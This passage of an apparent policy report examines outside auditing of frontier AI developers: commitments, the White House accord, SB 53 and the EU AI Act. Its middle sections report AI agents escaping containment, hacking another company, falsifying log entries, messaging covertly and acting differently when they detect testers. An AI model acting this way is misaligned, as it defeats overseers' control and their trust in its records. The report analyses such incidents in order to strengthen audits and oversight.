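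The one-day figure comes from OpenAI. A fast response shows that the report reached somebody with the authority to act, but the fix might block only the exact attack in the report. The government testers could best check this by repeating their attack and then trying variations on it. They could also record how long they need to find the next flaw. If finding one takes an hour in one round and three weeks in the next, with similar staff and access, the safeguards have probably improved.

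Outsiders have less information about the two government bodies' work with OpenAI than about METR's reviews. OpenAI's November 2025 account of outside testing explains how the company responded to the gpt-oss reviewers but only briefly mentions its work with the government bodies. Governments have a good reason not to publish working attacks, but they could publish how many flaws they reported, how long each took to fix and how many they confirmed were fixed.

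### The 2026 investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of other companies, including the AI company Hugging Face. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the research groups METR and Redwood Research would assess how the models had behaved. OpenAI and the outside reviewers published their findings on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts OpenAI's report at 37 pages and the outside analysis at 91.

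OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI said it chose 13 July as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on that day. The investigators did not examine the unauthorised messages that agents had been sending each other since May, or the agents' break-ins to more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

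The agreement also fixed seven questions: which models took part, what their instructions were, in what order events happened, how the agents reasoned, whether they tried to conceal anything, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The day before the agreement, METR had published its own ideas for investigating such incidents. These included three questions outside the agreement's scope: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

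The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to prevent another incident, all of which an auditor would have wanted to examine. They therefore had no mandate to recommend fixes or check them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. OpenAI later acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant that activity was. A study of the agents' behaviour could not establish why the company had communicated the warning so poorly internally.

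Two METR employees and one from Redwood carried out the investigation. OpenAI planned for two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. With the extra visits, the number of records they had of agents' activity grew from about 285 to about 1,300. They also corrected some early misunderstandings. For example, they learned on the third visit that a label in the messages, which they had taken for a stage of a project, was an agent's name.

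The investigators could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. The investigators could therefore study what the model had done but could not test whether different instructions would change its behavior.

Most of the records were too long for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, to search and summarise them. Agents running that model had also taken part in the attack. METR found that the model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and could not rule out that it had lied. Agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of the records, mostly as small tests. Future auditors of AI companies may also have to rely on logs that are too long to read and that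 the systems being audited can tamper with.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some background on how the main model was trained and used. METR stated at the front of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the text noted it. Such a statement let METR warn readers if something important had been removed, though METR could not print the missing material.

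METR also disclosed its own incentives. It took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI to analyse the records. It depends on good relationships with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators after the next incident. It acknowledged that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by its substantive conclusions. The supply-chain and Gujarat auditors described earlier had similar reasons to please whoever could hire them again, though few of them would have disclosed this.

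### Was it independent enough?

Critics thought the team was too small and the scope too narrow. Some argued that nobody should call a report independent if the company under investigation can redact it and decide whether to invite the investigators again. METR itself wants more than it got, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to training data and the ability to run the models involved.

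Defenders pointed out that OpenAI had let outsiders in during its own investigation and had given them more time and data when they asked. METR spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, described them as forthcoming, and called the exercise "an excellent precedent". The public also learned more than it would have from the company alone. A critical commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, complained that OpenAI's technical report, unlike METR's, quoted almost none of the models' reasoning. OpenAI did quote short extracts in a separate blog post.

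Both sides are partly right, because the terms affected some conclusions more than others. OpenAI supplied enough records for METR to give a fairly reliable account of what the agents did to Hugging Face, but METR could not determine from those records whether OpenAI's research was now safe, and did not claim to. Readers may mistake METR's careful account of the incident for reassurance that the research is now safe.

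The return visits support the view that auditing can work through cooperation, since the investigators asked for better evidence and got it without any legal power to demand it. But OpenAI could have refused at any point. An investigator with legal powers could have insisted on seeing what happened after 13 July.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made large and expensive changes after the incident. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), it said it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. It also strengthened the isolation of its test environments and extended its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored.

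Staff who receive the most serious alerts must now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop or restart a run. It also describes new training to teach models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents.

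OpenAI's evidence that the monitoring works comes from its own tests. The company wrote that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it had used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. A detector adjusted after one attack will probably do well on records of that attack, and may do worse on a different one.

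TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that a second escape soon followed, on 20 September, when an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of a restricted training environment and OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. In August, the company had said it was designing its controls so that one compromised component would not be enough to reach the internet. The September escape suggests that those controls were incomplete or did not work as intended.

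OpenAI then went further. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines for setting out the evidence that a training run is safe before it continues. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and training without live internet access. The company also uses its strongest models to keep testing its containment. Audits are supposed to produce demanding changes to daily practice like these, but almost everything outsiders know about them comes from OpenAI.

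### How much was due to the review?

The order of events offers some help in separating the review from other pressures.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the incident |
| 29 to 31 July | METR's first visit |
| 5 to 6 August | METR's second visit |
| 7 August | OpenAI decides that a new model, Astra, may have critical hacking abilities |
| 15 to 16 August | METR's third visit |
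| 18 August | OpenAI announces the training pause |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |
| 20 September | A second escape leads to another pause |
| 18 November | OpenAI describes its new safeguards |

METR's published report cannot have caused the August pause, which came first. METR had given OpenAI private drafts, which might have contributed to the pause. But if the two weeks were over when OpenAI announced the pause, it had begun by 4 August, when METR had made only one short visit. OpenAI had also restricted some research immediately after the incident, before METR arrived.

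OpenAI attributed the August pause to the incident itself and to Astra's abilities, and did not mention METR. Its explanation fits the dates, though a company may prefer to take credit for its own decisions. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also linked the pause to the model's escape. The September pause followed a different incident, and the ability to stop a job within 35 seconds looks like a response to the kill switch that had just failed.

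Pressure also came from elsewhere. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) described resignations, reports of further security problems, and warnings from former researchers that had spread widely online. A company whose agents have broken into another firm's servers also has to consider legal claims, whatever a reviewer writes. All these pressures arrived within a few weeks, so nobody can measure how much each one contributed.

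METR's investigation probably influenced OpenAI's understanding more than its decisions. OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's work, and both identified impossible tasks and cooperation between agents as causes. OpenAI then directed new training at both problems. OpenAI might have reached the same conclusions alone, since its staff were studying the same events with more data.

Cause and effect are much easier to trace in the earlier reviews. METR asked for a better biology test, and OpenAI ran one. METR also questioned Anthropic's claim about training pressure, and Anthropic corrected it. In the 2026 investigation, METR had no mandate to recommend fixes, so there is no list of recommendations to compare with what OpenAI did next. The changes OpenAI made after that investigation were the largest in practice, but they are also the hardest to attribute to an outside review.

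The table shows the clearest change connected to each review and who confirmed it.

| Review | Clearest change connected to it | Who confirmed the change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss tests | Corrected a biology test and ran the models again | METR, from the published paper |
| Anthropic's sabotage report | Corrected its account of training pressure | METR, from the revised report |
| Government testing of ChatGPT Agent | Fixed two security flaws within a business day | OpenAI, in its own account |
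| The 2026 investigation at OpenAI | Gave investigators more time and far more records | METR, which used them |

The investigation may matter more for how OpenAI handles future incidents. OpenAI's September guidelines include a section on investigating model misbehavior. If the company invites outsiders back after another serious incident and lets them examine its safeguards and repairs, METR's decision to accept narrow terms in 2026 will look like a reasonable first step. If it offers the same terms or worse, critics will have a stronger case that the arrangement mainly served OpenAI.

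## What have frontier AI developers agreed to, and what binds them?

Since 2023, frontier developers have promised to let outsiders test their models, to protect them from theft and, most recently, to hire external auditors. Almost all of these promises are voluntary. California and the European Union can fine developers that break certain safety rules, but neither California's main frontier AI law nor the EU's AI Act requires the general outside audit that six companies have promised the White House.

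### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised:

- to have insiders and outside experts attack their models in search of weaknesses, which the industry calls red-teaming;
- to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief who has them can run a copy;
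- to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do.

The original commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company behind the frontier could sign without having any model they covered. For the September signatories, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best model.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their wording. The commitment on weights, for example, became three: storing the weights securely, running a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it. A company earned a point for each indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Its score was the share of the 30 points it earned.

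Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (76%). Two people awarding points at random, at the study's average rate of 53%, would have agreed about half the time, so the scores involved a good deal of judgement. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments didn't specify what a company had to do to meet them. The team settled the disagreements by discussion.

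Of the six companies that signed the 2026 accord, all but xAI had also signed in 2023. The table gives the scores of those five.

| Company | Overall | Red-teaming | Weight security | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 100% | 67% | 71% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Google | 77% | 67% | 33% | 86% |
| Meta | 67% | 67% | 0% | 71% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 67% | 0% | 86% |
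| Average of all 16 signatories | 53% | 35% | 17% or 23% | 64% |

Microsoft scored 73% and Amazon 67%. Most of the others scored 50% or less, and Apple came last with 13%.

Wang and colleagues report two different averages for weight security, 17% in their summary and 23% in their detailed scores. The averages differ because Palantir has 0% in the summary and 100% in the detailed scores. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point for weight security.

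The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many companies got full marks only because they made no models that produce either. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%. Half of the 16 companies had published evidence of outside red-teaming, the promise closest to an audit. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published evidence of testing for every risk on the White House's list.

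These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company that guarded its weights well but didn't say so would score zero, even though it might have had good security reasons for not disclosing this. Scores can also be too high, because the researchers accepted companies' own documents as evidence. Meta's partnerships with two child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. On the ladder of evidence from acceptance to lasting improvement, a point means roughly that the company reported completing the action.

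The scores also can't show that the commitments changed anything. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, although both had more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect a selection effect, in which the first group's business practices already fit the promises better. Every company earned the point for describing its model's capabilities, which a company that wants customers would do anyway.

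They recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would count as completion, fit each company's role in the industry, and require a public progress report, perhaps after six months. Anthropic already had a web page listing what it had done on each of its commitments. Outsiders can check the claims on such a page, though the page itself doesn't prove the work was done well.

### Testing by governments

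Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Both signed agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The agreements let the institute work with the companies' models directly, before and after release, to assess their risks. UK AISI also tests models with developers' consent. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested a model from each company before its release and published reports on both.

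Neither testing body is a regulator, and neither can legally block or delay a release, whatever it finds. Their influence depends on the company wanting to know about a flaw and having time to fix it. OpenAI, for example, repaired the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within a day.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary US testing framework in August. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. The framework's terms remain unpublished, so the public cannot tell how long the testers have with a model or what a developer must do if the testers object to its release. The companies' welcome is hard to interpret because we can't see what they would have to give up, and the ICO's acceptance rates are hard to interpret for the same reason.

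A US request in September 2026 would also let American agencies see new models before UK AISI does. If, for example, a company allowed three weeks for government testing before a fixed release date and the American agencies took the first two, UK AISI would have one week to find problems and the company would have little time to fix them. The request would also put the smaller organisation first. America's CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

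CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been serving as acting director. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan, reported by The Information, to move three senior CAISSI officials. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, ABC News reported, citing two former officials, that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

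Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president would give CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and a tester with more influence might get quicker answers from developers. But the administration wants American companies to stay ahead in AI, and the Gujarat experiment gives some reason to worry about testers who depend on people with an interest in the result. If CAISI published its reports again, outsiders could at least compare them with UK AISI's results.

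### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general because Trump prefers the term. Some accounts list the sixth company as SpaceX and others as xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

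The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into other systems.
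2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

This structure is better than that of the 2023 commitments. It covers training as well as released products, which matters after a year in which models escaped from tests. It also gives the auditor's findings to directors who can order changes.

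The third layer is narrow because an auditor who assesses whether a company's controls work can start from the company's own list of controls, as PwC did at Facebook. Suppose a company requires a manager to approve every test in which a model can reach the internet. The auditor samples 40 such tests, finds 40 approvals and concludes that the control works. The sample would not include a model that got online through a gap in a filter, as OpenAI's did in September, because nobody would have classed its test as one with internet access.

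The words "or evaluator" give the company another choice. It might satisfy the third layer by hiring a firm to examine its whole system of controls, or a small team to test one model's safeguards. These options differ greatly in cost and in what they could find.

The companies were also already taking some of the steps, or had already promised to, according to an Associated Press report on the signing. A company could therefore comply with part of the accord without changing its practices.

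### Dates without a finish

The accord had no deadlines until early December 2026, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan lists them, citing a White House statement. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

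The deadline for hiring an auditor therefore comes a month before the deadline for the standards. If a company hires its auditor first, the contract may have to describe the work before anyone has decided what the controls should achieve. The auditor could help write the standards, which might improve them, but it would later be judging its own advice. Each company also sets its own minimum, so a company with undemanding standards could pass more easily than one with strict standards.

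The board committee's first meeting will probably come too early to consider an audit report. An auditor hired in late December would have about a month to learn how the company works, test its controls and write the report. The directors may spend the meeting reviewing plans instead.

No date requires the auditors to finish. A company could meet every deadline by the end of January without an auditor having reported a single finding. The reported terms also leave out several things that an outsider would need in order to judge the result:

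- a common standard for all six companies;
- a published version of the auditor's report;
- a time limit for fixing what the auditor finds;
- a rule on who may replace the auditor, and for what reasons.

The companies might agree to some of these later. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told reporters the accord was "a start," according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

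Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance and could gain from stricter rules about who may do the work. Her question is still fair, because back-checks were one of the changes that made auditors in Gujarat more honest, and the accord's reported terms include nothing like them.

### What "morally binding" means

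Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing it. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the companies. In November, ABC News reported that his administration had not explained how it would monitor them. The task force has since obtained dates, which is some progress, but they are useful only if somebody checks whether the companies met them.

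Supporters argue that a flexible agreement suits a fast-changing technology. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the public should rely so heavily on self-policing, and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

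The earlier evidence supports the sceptics where a fix is expensive and mainly protects other people. Members of Responsible Care, another voluntary code, did not cut pollution faster than comparable companies. A serious incident, such as an agent breaking into other firms' computers, can bring the six AI companies lawsuits, angry customers and new laws. Some safety work will therefore pay for itself, but the accord adds little pressure to do the rest.

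A broken promise could still have legal consequences. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and its first case against Facebook alleged that the company had broken its privacy promises. An AI company might face a similar charge if it falsely told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls. A pledge signed at the White House is a weaker basis for a case, because few customers will have relied on it. Duball also noted that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

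Lawsuits are a more immediate pressure. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" about its products. An audit could strengthen such claims against a company that ignores its findings. If an auditor had warned in writing about the gap that a model later used to escape, plaintiffs could argue that the company knew. This gives the company a reason to fix the gap, but also to ask the auditor to put less in writing. New York City's employers had a similar reason to keep bad audit results to themselves.

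### What American law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes the results of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

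The act does not require an audit. A developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but can decide how much to use them. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits from 2026, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

SB 53 could still make a voluntary audit harder to abandon. If a developer writes in its framework that an external auditor will examine its controls every year, then cancels the audit without changing the framework, it may have broken the law. It can change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a significant change. A company could therefore make its accord promises more credible by putting them in its California framework, though a more cautious company could leave them out or word them so loosely that almost any outside review would satisfy them.

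California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small for these companies. Suppose a safeguard cost $5 million and brought the company no other benefit. Even if the company were certain to be caught without it, a single maximum fine would be a fifth of the safeguard's cost, so a company that weighed only the fine would choose to pay it. But a public case would also damage the company's reputation, and several violations would mean several fines.

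*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Later laws include California's 2026 acts on independent verification organisations and a registry of auditors, and Illinois's law on frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like SB 53, relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. A company can use a public registry to find auditors, but it still needs a reason to hire one and act on the auditor's findings.

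There is no comparable federal law. Three proposals were circulating in Congress in early December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI draft would place government evaluators inside the companies. Both go well beyond a private audit because the company would not choose its examiners.

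The accord's signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. One signatory, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026), went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards these principles. A law would bind his competitors too, which would reduce the competitive disadvantage to Anthropic of being more careful than they are. However, Trump opposes federal legislation, and Duball described Congress as at an impasse.

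### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act puts more pressure on developers than any American measure now in force. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate and adversarially test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

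The act lets the Commission examine a model itself, starting with a request for documents. If these are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. The act does not require developers to hire an auditor every year, whereas the Digital Services Act requires this of large platforms. METR had no power to demand access at OpenAI, where it could not run the main model involved in the Hugging Face incident.

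The Commission can then require the company to reduce a risk, and can restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, so even a 2% chance of the maximum fine would justify spending up to €6 million on a fix.

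If a company under scrutiny offers to take steps against a serious risk, the act also lets the Commission accept the offer and make it legally binding. The company still helps write the terms, so it can propose a fix that its engineers know will work, but it can no longer drop the fix once attention has moved elsewhere. This is close to the pyramid of responses that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended.

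Developers can also sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security, but Meta refused. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. The outsiders evaluate the model, so they would not necessarily learn whether staff had ignored a warning.

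The effect of these powers depends on whether the Commission uses them. To do so, it needs staff who can understand a frontier model, and it must be willing to confront companies whose products many Europeans use. In early December 2026, its enforcement powers were only four months old, too new to show how often it will use them.

The table compares the main arrangements. The entries for the accord reflect its reported terms.

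| Instrument | Who picks the auditor or evaluator | What is published | If the company ignores the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 White House commitments | The company picks its outside testers | Reports on models' abilities and limits | No penalty |
| Testing agreements with CAISSI and UK AISI | The government bodies do the testing | Some results, though CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports | The company can still release the model |
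| White House accord, 2026 | The company | No requirement to publish the audit | The board committee is supposed to act, but there is no legal penalty |
| California's SB 53 | The company, if it uses one | The safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | No penalty unless the company also breaks the act or its own framework, then up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, for its own evaluations | No general duty to publish an evaluation in full | Orders to reduce the risk, limits on sale or withdrawal, and fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

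## What would an agreement with a frontier developer need in order to change practice?

An agreement would need to let somebody outside the company choose the auditor, check the finished audit and publish the results, and it would need to penalize neglect. Evidence from other industries supports these terms fairly well, but it is less helpful for applying them to frontier AI, where few people are qualified to audit, developers can withdraw access, much of the evidence is secret, and a company may replace a model before anyone acts on a finding.

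### What carries over to AI

The findings about incentives should carry over to AI, because they concern people's jobs and money more than any particular technology. An AI auditor who hopes for another contract faces the same temptation as the auditors whom Gujarat's factories hired. Brundage and colleagues also cite a warning from aviation. By the time Boeing built the 737 MAX, the US aviation regulator had delegated so much authority that the company certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees meant to represent the regulator perceived undue pressure from managers. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

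The methods for keeping auditors honest are harder to copy. Random assignment and back-checks need a large pool of auditors, and Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist non-profits and government bodies had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. If there were 300, and six audits each needed 25 people, the audits would occupy half of them. The back-checkers would have to come from the other half, many of whom would know the auditors.

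California's new auditor registry, described in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), may help the pool of AI auditors grow. Product testing laboratories multiplied once manufacturers needed them, and AI auditors might too, though probably not in time for the first audits under the White House accord.

Access is also less secure than in a factory inspection, because a developer can decline to show an auditor its next model, while a factory can't hide its chimneys. The records an auditor most needs may also be the ones most worth stealing, such as model weights and details of training methods.

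Another problem is that a company may replace a model before fixing what an audit found. Suppose an audit begins on the day a company releases a model and takes three months. The company needs two more months to fix what the auditor found, but replaces the model four months after release. It can truthfully close the recommendation without having fixed anything, and the new model may have the same fault. An auditor can partly avoid this by recommending procedures, such as running a test before every release, that still apply after the company retires a model.

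Brundage and colleagues suggest checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor the behaviour of released systems automatically. Each certificate would name the model version and safety settings it covered, and would lapse if either changed materially.

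Finally, AI safety is harder to measure than pollution. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, notes that designing evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know is still very difficult. Models' answers can also depend on who seems to be testing them. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an August 2026 study by the non-profit lab Transluce, which gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer AI lab employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do.

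The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that sampling ordinary use does not reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor probably needs both staged tests, to look for dangers that have not yet arisen, and samples of real use, to check whether the model behaved differently in the tests.

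### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, covers deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft and tampering, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It sets out four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditor sees and how far readers can rely on the conclusion. Its cost estimates are loose.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
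|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with some safeguards off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Some access to the model's internals, samples of logs, records of decisions and incidents, and interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
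| 3: high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, and several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

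Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected level 2 to be practical by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if investment began soon. Level 2 looks like the right target for the accord's first audits. It is the lowest level at which auditors investigate whether staff follow the written policies, so a level 1 audit could easily miss decoupling.

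At the two lower levels, an auditor may catch a company's mistakes but is unlikely to catch deliberate deception. Level 1 auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. Level 2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. Financial auditors also have a weak record of detecting fraud, despite their long experience and detailed standards.

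Deception is hard to rule out because the auditor has to establish that nothing important is missing. Brundage and colleagues propose accounting for the company's computing power. If its chips could run for a total of 100 million hours in a quarter and the auditor traces 97 million hours to known work, a secret training run can have used at most 3 million. This accounting limits how large a hidden project could be, but it would not reveal that someone had switched off a safety filter or carried model weights out on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues would therefore also reward employees who report hidden work. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it.

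The AI systems may also deceive auditors. Brundage and colleagues thought in January that AI was at least a few months away from being able to plan in very sophisticated ways to undermine an audit. The falsified records in the July incident at OpenAI were an early example, though most were small tests.

Many of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that assess AI, which could gain from more auditing. They also based the levels largely on practice in other fields, since nobody has yet tested whether a level 3 audit makes a company safer than a level 1 audit does.

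### How far should an auditor trust the company?

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, Singer and colleagues defend an approach that starts with more trust. The law lets developers design their own safety practices because they have much of the expertise, and government bodies then verify their claims. Legislators also learn which risks and safeguards matter before they write stricter rules. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

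Critics think the law provides too little verification. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that without a robust requirement for outside verification, California may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Suppose a developer states that its safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests, but the true figure is 70%. An official can confirm that the developer published a figure, but someone has to test the safeguards to find out that the figure is wrong.

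The experts Krywko interviewed doubt that auditors inside a company would remain independent enough to audit it well. Amodei wants to place evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Chiodo called this "extremely naive". He argued that auditors need access to people above all, and that a million documents would be as useless to them as none. But he worried that auditors with a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks would find it hard to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor, called the arrangement a "recipe for cultural capture".

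The two concerns conflict, because auditors can't talk to staff every day and remain strangers. American regulators accept some closeness when they place inspectors in nuclear plants and large banks, but those inspectors work for the government. An embedded AI evaluator might need the company's goodwill to stay. A contract could require that the embedded evaluators rotate and that a separate team do the re-check. The supply-chain audits give some support for rotation, since returning auditors recorded fewer violations.

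### Terms for a contract

The table turns the evidence into eight contract terms. The numbers are illustrations that the parties could change.

| Term | What the contract could require |
|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | An outside body assigns an auditor from an approved list, and the company can object only to a conflict of interest or a security risk |
| Funding | The company pays a fixed sum into a separate fund before the audit begins, including the cost of the re-check |
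| Conclusions | The company can correct facts and request redactions, but the auditor decides what to conclude |
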